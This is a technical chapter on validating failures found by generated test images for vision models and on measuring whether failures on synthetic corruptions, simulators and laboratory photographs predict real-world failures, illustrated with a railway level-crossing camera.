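When a search program reports 1,000 failures, it has found 1,000 images on which the model's answer differs from the label the program expected. Sometimes the expected label is wrong, and sometimes no answer would be right. Such false failures arise in three ways:

- Nobody can label the image. The simulated fog at the level crossing is so thick that a person sees only grey.
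- The change altered the correct label. A patch covers the cyclist completely, so "empty track" is now the right answer.
- The generator drew something other than what the tester asked for. The prompt described a wheelchair user behind the barrier, but the picture shows an empty wheelchair.

A team that retrains its model on these images may teach it to see cyclists on an empty track.

### Why false failures collect among the failures

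Even when a generator produces few invalid images, many of the images that a model gets wrong can be invalid. *DILLEMA* (2025) describes a program that edits photographs with a diffusion model. People checked 300 randomly chosen edited images and found only one that had lost its original label. But among the images that a ResNet-18 classifier got wrong, they judged only 82.7% valid.

This happens because a model nearly always "fails" on a spoiled image. Let $v$ be the share of spoiled images in the test, $a$ the model's reported failure rate on them and $e$ its failure rate on the good ones. The share of reported failures that are false is then

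$$\frac{va}{va+(1-v)e}$$

If 1% of the test images are invalid and the model fails on 90% of those and 5% of the valid ones, 15% of its reported failures are false. If a better model fails on only 1% of the valid images, 48% of its reported failures are false. Checking therefore matters more as models improve, and testers need to check the images the model fails on, because a random sample of the generator's output can look almost perfect.

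### Five generators and 220 assessors

Riccio and Tonella measured how often five test generators produce false failures. DeepXplore brightens or darkens an image or adds small patches to it, and DLFuzz adds faint noise. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations make their changes inside a generative model, before it produces the image. DeepJanus converts a digit into a line drawing, bends the lines and converts the result back into an image.

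The tasks were to classify handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers cropped from street photographs (SVHN) and ImageNet photographs. To limit the cost, Riccio and Tonella started every generator from images of a five for the digit tasks and a pizza for ImageNet. Each generator produced 100 images for each digit task and 20 for ImageNet, all of which the classifier got wrong. They left DeepJanus out of the ImageNet task because they found no good way to describe such photographs as line drawings. Two of the 220 crowdworkers looked at each image and either chose a class or said that it showed none.

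| Generator | Digits: valid | Digits: label kept | House numbers: valid | House numbers: label kept | ImageNet: valid | ImageNet: label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% | 90% | 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% | 100% | 95% |
| Sinvad | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% | 60% | 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% | – | – |

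"Label kept" is the share of valid images that people still gave the original label. On house numbers, Sinvad produced more valid images than DeepXplore, but it usually turned the five into another convincing digit, such as a one. Multiplying the two columns gives about 8% true failures for Sinvad and 61% for DeepXplore, so a tester who checked only validity would have chosen the worse generator.

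The percentages exclude images if the two assessors disagreed about whether they were valid. The excluded images make up more than a quarter of the house-number images and half of Sinvad's ImageNet images. Many of these were probably hard to label with confidence.

### How automatic validators work

Riccio and Tonella also ran two automatic validators. Both use a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from that code. The autoencoder is trained on the same images as the classifier. It rebuilds an image less accurately when the image differs from those training images, so a large reconstruction error suggests that the image doesn't belong to the task.

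The validators differ in how they set the threshold. Dola (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, introduced DAIV, which needs a collection of anomalies. For house numbers, these were small photographs of animals and vehicles. DAIV tries many thresholds and keeps the one that best separates the anomalies from ordinary images. The other validator, SelfOracle, fits a gamma distribution to the reconstruction errors $E$ of the training images. The tester chooses a false-alarm rate $\alpha$, the share of familiar images that the validator may wrongly reject, and the threshold $\tau$ follows from

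$$P(E>\tau)=\alpha$$

Riccio and Tonella set $\alpha$ to 0.01%.

Averaged over the three tasks, the validators accepted 84% of the generated images and agreed with people on 78%. Riccio and Tonella call this a good match, but people also accepted most of the images. A program that accepted every single one would have agreed with them on about 88%, averaged in the same way. Adding up the counts for all tasks gives a clearer picture:

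| Validator | Rejected, of 95 images that people called invalid | Rejected, of 819 images that people could label |
|---|---|---|
| DAIV | 40 | 216 |
| SelfOracle | 29 | 107 |

On MNIST, the validators were too strict about harmless differences. The original digits have a completely black background, and DLFuzz adds a little noise to it. DAIV rejected 59 of 99 DLFuzz digits, although people could read all of them.

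On ImageNet, the validators accepted everything, including jumbled pictures in which people saw no real object. ImageNet contains so many textures and edges that an autoencoder trained on it can rebuild almost any picture. Using photographs of celebrities as anomalies didn't help DAIV, because the autoencoder could rebuild many of those too.

Dola used the autoencoder method to argue that existing generators produce many invalid tests, and that these tests inflate coverage, a measure of how much of a network the test images activate. The warning about coverage is sensible, but Dola's count of invalid tests can't be more reliable than the autoencoder used to identify them.

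### When a filter removes the failures that matter

A validator can reject valid images because they differ from the images it was trained on. The model under test is likely to fail on those images too, since it learned from the same training images. For example, the test generator DeepJanus drew house numbers as black-and-white outlines, unlike any street photograph. The validator SelfOracle rejected 75 of the 76 images on which the human assessors agreed, including 46 that people could read.

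In a hypothetical example, 10% of the valid test images at the level crossing show unfamiliar objects. The model fails on 40% of these images and 2% of the others, so its overall failure rate is 5.8%. If a validator discards half of the unfamiliar images, the measured rate drops to 4.0% because the results omit half of the model's failures on unfamiliar objects, possibly including a failure on an image of a runaway horse.

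Keeping the generator close to typical images carries a similar risk. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) did this for handwritten digits by limiting how far the generator could stray from its average output. Without the limit, two assessors accepted 44% of the failures as valid. The best setting raised this to 80%, while a stricter one gave 68%. Testers who use such a limit should check that the accepted images are still varied.

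It is better to automate the clear cases and send only the uncertain ones to people. In *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025) worked with a company that inspects power grids and wanted to turn photographs from South Korea into snowy Canadian scenes. Their program, HiL-TV, compares each altered image with its original on 13 measures of similarity, and a small classifier learns from human decisions which combinations of scores are acceptable. When the classifier isn't confident, a person decides, and the program retrains on that decision.

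HiL-TV reached an average accuracy of 97%. With the same manual effort, two validators that each use a single measure were at least about 13 percentage points less accurate. But people had already labelled between a quarter and three quarters of the images before these comparisons began. The method also needs an original image, so it doesn't suit scenes generated from text.

Ghobari and colleagues also treat two different defects as one. In one of their rejected pictures, a white-out hides the equipment, so even an expert couldn't find a fault. In another, the snowflakes make no sense. The second picture may still be valid even though it is unrealistic, so a team should record unrealistic pictures separately from invalid ones.

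### Diffusion models as generators

Newer generators produce better pictures, but they don't always produce a larger number of true failures. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) compared three kinds of generative model with the help of 364 assessors. The study dropped automatic validators because they don't check whether an image has kept its label. The table shows two of the three kinds, at the stronger of two perturbation settings. An image counts as valid only if both of its assessors accepted it.

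| Task | Generator | Reported failures | Valid | Valid with the original label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | GAN | 83 | 30 | 15 |
| House numbers | Diffusion | 95 | 22 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | GAN | 69 | 22 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Diffusion | 87 | 54 | 37 |
| Teddy bears | GAN | 85 | 71 | 23 |
| Teddy bears | Diffusion | 87 | 82 | 46 |
| Pizzas | GAN | 99 | 86 | 44 |
| Pizzas | Diffusion | 73 | 73 | 63 |

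A GAN is an older generator trained to fool a second network. The diffusion model did better on photographs of objects, but on house numbers it produced more apparent failures than the GAN but far fewer true ones. A team therefore has to measure false failures on its own task.

*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses a small added network to steer a diffusion model until the tested classifier gives a wrong answer. Every image they generated from ImageNet classes made the classifier fail. When 20 people looked at a sample of the images, they saw the original object 79% of the time, so about a fifth of the failures were doubtful. Two earlier generators scored lower, at 46% and 29%, although the 46% is based on only four images.

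The wording of the question may have affected these figures. Weissl and colleagues asked whether a named object was present, while Riccio and Tonella had people choose from a list. Naming the object in the question probably makes people more willing to say they see it.

### Attacked images that people also misread

Adversarial examples are assumed to keep their original labels because the permitted changes to the image are tiny. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption on CIFAR-10, using attacks that change each pixel value by at most 8 steps out of 255. Their best model classified 73.71% of 10,000 attacked images correctly. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then tried to label the 2,629 images it got wrong.

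Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the model and most of the people made the same wrong choice, because the attack had made the image look convincingly like another animal or vehicle. The rest were too unclear to recognise.

This lowers the highest score a model can reasonably reach. Even if people correctly labelled every image that the model did, they would average only 90.46% on the full set. Bartoldson and colleagues also predicted that robustness would plateau near 90%, by extrapolating from how it grows with model size and training data. A score of 74% is therefore about 16 points below human performance, although it is 26 points below a perfect score.

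Without the invalid images, the model scores 79.49% and the human estimate rises to 96.46%. These figures are somewhat generous, because nobody checked the 7,371 images that the model got right, and removing invalid images from the failures alone can only raise the score. The study is also small, and people misread more than a tenth of the unaltered versions of the same 2,629 images, so the attack didn't cause every error.

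The attack creates new images for each model, so the invalid images will differ from model to model. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier evidence that attack images fool people more easily when the attacked network was trained to resist attacks. Such a network probably relies more on the shapes that people use, so an attack has to change those shapes to succeed.

### Other models as judges

Checking thousands of images by hand is slow, so some testers use other models instead. In *Foundation Model-Oriented Robustness*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) alter an image step by step to increase the tested model's error. After each step, three large pretrained models vote on the label. The researchers stop when the majority no longer gives the original label, and keep the last image that passed.

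ResNet-50 kept 40% of its clean accuracy on the altered images, and a newer network called Swin kept 67%. These scores are relative to the judges, because the test excludes any image that most of the judges mislabel, even if a person could label it easily. The test therefore can't show whether a model handles those images better than the judges do. Zhang and colleagues use three judges because any one of them, such as CLIP, may mislabel images.

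A judge can also sort failures after the test. Duan, Lin and Yang (2026), in *VLTest*, tested models that answer questions about images, and altered the image, the question or both. Their judge first sees the original question with its known answer, then the altered version, and decides whether the answer still holds. Only in a separate step does it see what the tested model answered. It sorted 148,314 reported failures as follows:

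| Verdict | Share |
|---|---|
| Confirmed failure | 81.7% |
| Correct answer had changed | 14.8% |
| Invalid, or the judge abstained | 2.1% |
| The model's answer was right after all, for example a synonym | 1.4% |

In 8.3% of the cases where both parts had changed, the combination altered the correct answer even though neither change did so alone. A team that combines perturbations therefore also has to check the combined image.

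Nine graduate students checked samples of the verdicts. They agreed with 89–95% of the confirmed failures, depending on the task and the kind of failure, and with 85–95% of the rejections they saw. Duan and colleagues chose a judge from outside the tested models' families. For the filters that removed unsuitable images beforehand, they avoided an image encoder that two of the tested model families build on.

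That precaution is worthwhile because models often make the same mistakes. If the railway's model and the judge both miss a cyclist behind the barrier, the judge will mark "empty track" as correct and delete a real failure. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found this pattern in text tasks. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from their own company or family, because they accepted wrong answers they would also have given.

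Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine language models on a text task. For $k$ judges with average correlation $\bar\phi$, the number of independent judges that would be equally informative is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

The nine models are equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such item. With the same correlation, three image judges would be equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. The correlation may differ for images, but a team can measure it by comparing the judges' answers with people's on a few hundred of its own pictures.

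Judges can also check whether a generator drew what the tester requested. In *GenOlympiad* (2026), an automatic check matched the majority pass-or-fail verdict of three people on 95.3% of 365 questions about generated images. Agreement depends on the task, though. In *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* (2026), Claude Opus 5 sorted images by how they followed or departed from their prompts. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the model's agreement with people was 0.41 for one difficult group of prompts, compared with 0.75 between two people.

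### A checking procedure

The railway's team could check its reported failures in this order:

1. Pass some unaltered photographs through the generator and look at the results. Duan and colleagues found that merely encoding and rebuilding an image changed the correct answer for 2–6% of their inputs. For scenes generated from text, check first that the requested objects are there.
2. Show each reported failure to two people who know the crossing, without the expected label or the model's answer. They choose a label or "cannot tell", and a third person settles disagreements.
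3. Ask separately whether the crossing's camera could have taken the picture. Mark unrealistic images, but don't delete them.
4. Discard invalid images. Give the others their correct label and compare the model's answer with it again.
5. Repeat the check on a random sample of the images the model passed. If a patch hides the cyclist and the model still answers "cyclist", the program has counted a mistake as a success.
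6. Use validators and judges to decide which images people look at first. Have people check a random sample of everything these tools reject.

Suppose the team ran 5,000 tests and got 1,000 reported failures. Human reviewers find that 160 of the failed images are invalid. In 168 of the remaining 840, the correct label has changed and the model's answer matches the new label, which leaves 672 true failures. From the sample of passed images, the team estimates that 80 of the 4,000 are invalid and the rest are scored correctly. The estimated failure rate is then 672 out of 4,760 valid tests, or 14.1% instead of 20%.

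If two people each look at all 1,000 failures for 15 seconds per image, the work takes a little over eight hours in total. A team that only wants the failure rate can check 200 chosen at random. If 134 of them are true failures, the share for the whole set is probably between 61% and 73%. Before repairing the model, however, the team should check every image it plans to use for training.

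## Measuring whether synthetic failures predict real ones

Once the railway's team has checked its reported failures, it has a list of genuine mistakes on images that people can label, but the images are still artificial. If the model misses a cyclist in simulated fog, the team needs to find out whether it also misses cyclists in real fog before spending money to fix it.

### Three kinds of transfer

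Transfer is the extent to which results on artificial cases predict results on real images. People who say that a synthetic test "transfers" may be making any of these claims:

- Models that do better on the synthetic test also do better on real images.
- The model has the same failure modes on both, such as missing people in dark clothing.
- The model fails on the same individual scenes.

If supplier A's model misses more people than supplier B's in both simulated and real fog, the synthetic test ranks the two models correctly. But A's model may miss people in dark clothing in simulated fog and people far from the camera in real fog, in which case fixing the first weakness won't fix the second. Even if dark clothing causes trouble in both, the model may miss different pedestrians in the simulated and real pictures. This hardly matters for a repair, but it matters a lot to a team using the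 synthetic results to pick individual scenes for physical trials.

The best-known studies concern the ranking of models, so they can't settle the other two claims.

### Effective robustness

Better models tend to do better on every test, which makes it hard to tell whether a synthetic test measures anything beyond general accuracy. Taori and colleagues investigated this by evaluating 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 test conditions. For the 78 models developed without special measures for robustness, accuracy on ImageNet almost perfectly predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs collected by repeating ImageNet's procedure.

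Taori and colleagues therefore define effective robustness as accuracy beyond this prediction:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is the accuracy of model $f$ on ordinary images, $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is its accuracy on shifted images, and $\beta(x)$ is the shifted accuracy expected of a standard model whose ordinary accuracy is $x$. $\beta$ comes from converting every accuracy $a$ to $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$ and fitting a straight line to the standard models. The conversion keeps all predicted accuracies between 0 and 100%.

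For example, Google trained a classifier called NoisyStudent using 300 million extra images. A standard model with the same ImageNet accuracy would be expected to lose 8.6 percentage points on ImageNetV2. NoisyStudent lost 7.5, so its effective robustness is $8.6-7.5=1.1$ points. That is a small gain for so much extra data, and another network trained on the same collection had an effective robustness of −0.23 points.

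High effective robustness ($\rho$) doesn't make a model useful. Training a network on adversarial examples helps it resist them but usually lowers its accuracy on ordinary images. Networks trained this way had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test that counts a video frame as a failure if the model misclassifies any similar frame nearby. But the ResNet-50 versions were, on average, 8.5 points less accurate on this test than a normally trained ResNet-50. Taori and colleagues call this difference in accuracy relative robustness, and they want a good method to improve both relative and effective robustness.

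### Why the correlations of 2020 were so low

Taori and colleagues then asked whether models with high robustness to synthetic changes also had high effective robustness on unmodified photographs. They left out the standard models and correlated the two quantities across the rest:

| Real images | Correlation with robustness to corruptions | Correlation with robustness to adversarial attacks |
|---|---|---|
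| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet (objects in varied scenes) | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| Video frames, ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| Video frames, YTBB-Robust | 0.52 | 0.36 |

A correlation of 0.24 means that robustness to corruptions accounts for about 6% of the variation in effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Taori and colleagues concluded that an average over many corruptions is not a comprehensive measure of robustness, and their results justify that conclusion for the models of the time.

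The results are much weaker evidence on whether simulated fog predicts real fog. ImageNetV2 consists of ordinary web photographs that resemble ImageNet's, with no added emphasis on bad weather or faulty cameras, so there is little reason to expect robustness to noise or fog to help on it. There was also little variation to predict, since even the best of the accurate models exceeded the line by only 2.1 points, and sampling error on 10,000 photographs is about 0.4 points.

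The higher correlations for video frames are consistent with this interpretation, because video often contains blur and compression. On the YTBB frames, training a ResNet-50 on JPEG compression raised its accuracy by 6.3 points and gave it an effective robustness of 5.4 points. The same training didn't help consistently on other natural shifts, and Taori and colleagues do not determine the cause.

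They also found that some single corruptions, including brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted results on ImageNetV2 and similar datasets better than others. But models trained on those two corruptions had no substantial effective robustness on those datasets. A synthetic test can therefore predict fairly well how existing models will do and still be a poor training target.

### Which gains carried over

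Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, reached a more favourable conclusion with different photographs. They collected 1,000 pictures by searching Flickr for ImageNet class names plus the word "blurry". Every method they tested that improved accuracy on ImageNet-C also improved it on these pictures. They also collected ImageNet-R, 30,000 pictures of paintings, toys, embroidery and other renditions of ImageNet objects, and used photographs of shopfronts from Google Street View.

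Two of the training methods were the overlaying scheme AugMix and DeepAugment, which passes the image through another network with disturbed internal values. The table shows ResNet-50's error rates:

| Test images | Ordinary training | AugMix | DeepAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, 200 classes | 7.9% | 7.1% | 7.5% |
| Renditions of the same classes | 63.9% | 58.9% | 57.8% |
| Shopfronts in the US, Canada and Mexico | 27.2% | 26.6% | 30.5% |
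| Shopfronts in France | 56.7% | 55.4% | 59.1% |

AugMix and DeepAugment together reduced the error on renditions to 53.2%, although neither method produces paintings or embroidery. Neither helped much with the French shopfronts. AugMix improved the results in France by 1.3 points, which is small compared with the 29.5-point gap between France and North America, and DeepAugment made the results worse in both places.

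Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of change. Renditions and blurry photographs differ from ordinary ones in texture and fine detail, which the augmentations also alter. A French pharmacy differs in its architecture and signs, which a network cannot learn about from blurred or recoloured images. This explanation also accounts for the correlations in the table above, but it is partly post hoc, because nobody measured in advance how similar the augmentations were to the real changes. Mintun and colleagues' minimal sample distance measures such similarity between artificial transformations, but applying it to real fog would require photographs of the same places with and without fog.

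The two teams disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Taori and colleagues found an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R for the combination of DeepAugment and AugMix. The two teams disagree mainly about which photographs should represent "the real world". A team that knows its camera and site doesn't need to settle that question, but it does need real photographs of its own conditions.

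Hendrycks and colleagues overstated their evidence when they called ImageNet-C a proxy for real-world robustness in general. Their blurry photographs support that claim for blur but provide no evidence about real noise, snow or fog.

### Synthetic and real bad weather

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader et al., 2025) directly tested whether failures on synthetic corruptions predict failures in real weather. The study used segmentation models trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes from Germany and neighbouring countries in ordinary weather. For the synthetic conditions, it applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions to the 500 Cityscapes validation images, all at severity 3 because earlier work had found level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong. For the real conditions, it used ACDC, which contains similar streets at night and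 in fog, rain and snow. The score was the overlap between predicted and true areas, averaged over the classes.

| Synthetic test | Real test | Correlation across models | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 0.53 to 0.89 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 0.72 to 0.94 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 0.40 to 0.84 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | −0.04 to 0.65 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | −0.13 to 0.60 |

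The intervals assume 26 independent models, the number of network combinations that Agnihotri and colleagues list for Cityscapes. Many of the networks share components, so the true uncertainty is greater. Even so, synthetic snow clearly predicts real snow better than synthetic fog predicts real fog.

Failures on synthetic snow predict failures on real snow well, even though the two look quite different to a person, so judging realism by eye would have given the wrong answer. The poor result for brightness is less surprising. Conditions that share a name or a physical quantity can still differ, and ImageNet-C's brightness corruption makes pictures lighter, while night makes them darker.

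The frost corruption may predict real fog better than the fog corruption does because it lays a semi-transparent photograph of ice over the picture, which Agnihotri and colleagues suggest may affect models much as fog does. ImageNet-C's fog also ignores distance, which may explain its weak correlation with real fog, so depth-aware fog would be the obvious thing to test next. But the intervals for frost and fog overlap, and anyone who tries 15 corruptions against real fog will probably find one that fits well by luck. A team should confirm such a match on new models before replacing its fog test with frost.

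The overall correlation doesn't justify the conclusion by Agnihotri and colleagues that researchers no longer need to collect photographs of bad weather. A correlation can be high even if every model loses twice as much performance in real snow as in synthetic snow, so it can't give a failure rate. The overall figure also averages over weather conditions, and the correlation is weakest for fog, which would matter most to a railway in a foggy valley.

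### How much of the correlation is general quality

Agnihotri and colleagues correlate raw scores, so part of the 0.759 may simply reflect that some of the models are better than others in any weather. Their networks range from a design of 2015 to several from 2023. Effective robustness would remove this influence. If the scores on clean images are available, a partial correlation does much the same:

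$$r_{sr\cdot c}=\frac{r_{sr}-r_{sc}\,r_{rc}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{sc}^2)(1-r_{rc}^2)}}$$

Here $r_{sr}$ is the correlation between synthetic and real scores, and $r_{sc}$ and $r_{rc}$ are their correlations with clean scores, respectively. If both correlations with clean scores were 0.85, the 0.759 would shrink to 0.13, and the synthetic test would add almost no information beyond the clean test. If both were 0.5, the 0.759 would shrink only to 0.68.

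General quality can't explain the whole pattern, though. If it did, synthetic fog should predict real fog about as well as synthetic snow predicts real snow, but it doesn't. The models do differ enough in real fog for a synthetic test to predict their results, since frost reaches 0.680.

Whether the influence of general quality is a problem depends on how the scores will be used. A buyer who only wants the model that works best in real fog can use raw scores, but should check whether the clean scores rank the models the same way, since those require no extra testing. A developer who has added fog to the training images needs effective or relative robustness to tell whether the addition helped in fog or the new network is better overall.

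### Photographing pictures under controlled conditions

Real weather changes many things at once, whereas laboratory photography lets researchers control the light and the camera while still recording what a real sensor does. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a screen in a dark room and photographed them with the ceiling lamps on and off. They varied the camera's sensitivity to light, shutter speed and aperture, producing the 202,000 photographs of ImageNet-ES.

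They then retrained a ResNet-50 on different mixtures and measured its accuracy on three test sets:

| Images used for retraining | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropped, resized and flipped | 85.8% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| The same, plus colour edits, AugMix and DeepAugment | 85.5% | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| Cropped, resized and flipped, half of them ImageNet-ES photographs | 86.0% | 51.8% | 55.8% |

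The digital augmentations raised accuracy on synthetic corruptions by 6.4 points but did not raise it on the photographs. The half-point difference in the last column is too small to show that they did harm. Including real photographs in the training set improved accuracy on other real photographs, as expected, since both came from the same room and screen.

A second result from Baek and colleagues seems to contradict this, but it is weaker evidence. A ready-made ResNet-50 trained with AugMix and DeepAugment reached 61.4% on ImageNet-ES, against 50.2% for the plain version. According to their table, the augmented network was also trained on a much larger image collection, so the 11.2-point difference can't be credited to the augmentations. The first experiment kept the starting network the same, although it covered only a short period of retraining.

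The average on ImageNet-ES also depends on the choice of camera settings. With the lamps on, the plain ResNet-50 classified 79.0% of photographs correctly in its best settings and 4.5% in its worst. Some photographs are so dark or bright that the object is no longer visible, and an average that includes them partly measures how many unusable settings were tested. ImageNet-C's severity scale has the same problem, but with synthetic corruptions instead of a real camera.

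### When the photography itself causes the failures

A screen emits its own light, so room lighting affects it less than it affects most objects. In *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) therefore made a second set, ImageNet-ES Diverse, with objects that don't emit light. They photographed 1,000 pictures under six lighting arrangements, using 27 manual camera settings and five automatic exposures for each, for a total of 192,000 photographs. They used the set to test Lens, a program that takes several photographs with different settings and keeps the one on which the vision model is most confident.

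The pictures in this set were prints on PVC banners. Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, suspected that the printing and framing had affected the results. They printed 20 of the pictures again and photographed them in four ways, with the same lamp levels and manual settings each time. The table gives the average accuracy of 12 model configurations on those 20 pictures:

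| Photographs | Automatic exposure | Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Released ImageNet-ES Diverse | 28.4% | 49.0% |
| Small print, wide view | 53.9% | 52.3% |
| Small print, zoomed in | 60.9% | 59.5% |
| Large print, wide view | 86.3% | 85.1% |
| Large print, zoomed in | 87.6% | 87.0% |

Enlarging the print alone raised accuracy with automatic exposure by 32 points. Lens had an advantage of more than 20 points on the released photographs, but this disappeared in all four new versions. A small trial with four real objects (a model dog, a frog and two cars) showed the same general trend.

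The comparison with the released set is rough, because Yuan and colleagues used only twenty pictures and could not reproduce the original lighting exactly. But the four new versions share the same lighting and still range from 54% to 88%. Print size is unrelated to any camera's working conditions, so a physical test can add artificial difficulties of its own. A team that photographs posters of pedestrians at its crossing should include some actual pedestrians to find out how much the posters affect the results.

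### Do the same images fail?

Wei and colleagues compared synthetic and physical results image by image, using both collections of laboratory photographs. They gave the highest risk scores to the images a classifier handled worst after synthetic corruption, and checked whether those were the images it failed on when they were photographed.

The measure is the probability that a randomly chosen picture that failed has a higher risk score than one that did not. Guessing gives 0.5. In mild conditions, where the classifiers averaged at least 40% accuracy, it was 0.854 for pictures on a screen and 0.801 for prints.

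The corrupted copies contain information about the individual picture, beyond the fact that some classes, such as small dark objects, are harder than others. Wei and colleagues tested this by giving each picture the score of another picture from the same class, and the results fell to 0.55 and 0.58.

In the most extreme print conditions, where average accuracy was below 20%, the result was 0.512. The photographs were so poor that almost everything failed, and the corrupted copies didn't predict the few exceptions. The doubts raised by Yuan and colleagues also apply to the print results, since some of the failures that the scores predicted may come from small prints and not from light or camera settings.

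This is the strongest evidence that synthetic tests can identify individual failures. This result and the 85% agreement between renderings and photographs in 3DB's studio test suggest that results on individual synthetic images can transfer to real ones when both show the same scene and the real conditions are not too severe.

### From the simulator to the road

Simulators for self-driving cars pose a harder problem, because one error changes where the car goes and therefore what its camera sees next. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a simulator can mislead. A simulator that is easier than reality gives engineers false confidence, while one that contains difficulties that don't exist on the road raises false alarms that waste their time.

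A review of 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality found that 94% reported some kind of measurement or validation, but only 61 combined measures of more than one type, such as camera image quality and the car's behaviour. A study that shows only that simulated images look realistic does not establish whether a car that fails in the simulator would also fail on the road.

A controlled comparison comes from Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*. They built a simulated copy of a small model car with a camera and a depth sensor, then ran hundreds of tests with two driving programs in matched scenarios on indoor tracks. Each of the three scenarios had two obstacles. The tests took four forms:

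| Form of test | Movement of the car | What the sensors supply |
|---|---|---|
| Pure simulation | Simulated | Simulated |
| Vehicle in the loop | Real | Simulated |
| Mixed reality | Real | Real, with virtual objects inserted |
| Real world | Real | Real |

Each step down the table replaces one simulated part, so the researchers could see which part caused the differences. Serious failures often took different forms in different kinds of test. Simulated sensor data contributed more to these differences than simulated movement did, and only the mixed-reality tests reproduced the real car's failures. This result counts against using purely simulated images to find failure modes and supports inserting virtual cyclists into real video, which a team can do if it has a real camera on site.

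The largest track measured about six metres by five, so the experiment does not measure failure rates on real roads. Lambertenghi and colleagues note in their later review that results from small cars do not by themselves show that the same results would hold for full-size vehicles.

Researchers have also used a full-size vehicle, but less systematically. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes two sets of simulated tests, with 9,726 and 1,056 scenarios, followed by a few experiments with a physical car. The car's perception deteriorated as the researchers expected from the simulations, which supports the direction of the effect. But a few experiments can't show how many of the 10,782 simulated results would hold for a real car, and recreating the dangerous ones among other road users would be unsafe.

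*In the Driver's Seat* (2026) reports interviews with engineers at several companies, who said that a simulator may be adequate for testing how a car plans its route but unsuitable for testing perception. Reflections, materials and shadows are expensive to reproduce. The engineers' experience agrees with the model-car experiment.

Running the same test in several simulators is a cheaper check. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) treats a failure as genuine if it occurs in all three simulators used and as invalid otherwise. This should remove many false alarms caused by one simulator's quirks. But if all three simulators draw wet roads too cleanly, failures that occur on real wet roads won't appear in any of them. The rule may also reject a real failure caused by headlight glare if only one simulator draws glare realistically.

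### A transfer check for one condition

A team can measure transfer for its own camera with three versions of each scene. At the level crossing, the railway could close the road on foggy mornings and photograph volunteers standing, cycling or sitting in a wheelchair at marked positions. It would photograph the same arrangements on clear mornings, with the same camera and at a similar hour, then add synthetic fog to those photographs.

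The synthetic fog should have the same density as the real fog. In the depth-aware fog model described earlier, visibility is roughly the distance at which 5% of the light from an object still arrives, so $\beta\approx 3/V$ for a visibility of $V$ metres. A measured visibility of 60 metres gives $\beta=0.05$. Since the camera is fixed, the team can measure the distances on site instead of estimating them with a network. Human reviewers should then check both foggy versions, and the team should set aside scenes in which no reviewer can find the person.

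Suppose 400 scenes remain in which the model finds the person in clear weather. The results in fog might look like this:

| | Missed in real fog | Found in real fog | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed in synthetic fog | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Found in synthetic fog | 18 | 322 | 340 |
| Total | 48 | 352 | 400 |

The model got the same result in synthetic and real fog on 88% of the scenes, but two unrelated tests with the same totals would agree on about 77%. Comparing failure rates in real fog is more useful. In real fog, the model failed half of the scenes it had failed in synthetic fog and 5% of those it had passed. The synthetic test also predicted 30 of the 48 real failures, or 62.5%. To calculate this share, the team must photograph scenes that the model passed in synthetic fog as well as those it failed.

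The failure rates are 15% in synthetic fog and 12% in real fog. With $b$ scenes missed only in synthetic fog, $c$ missed only in real fog and $n$ scenes in all, the standard error of the difference is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

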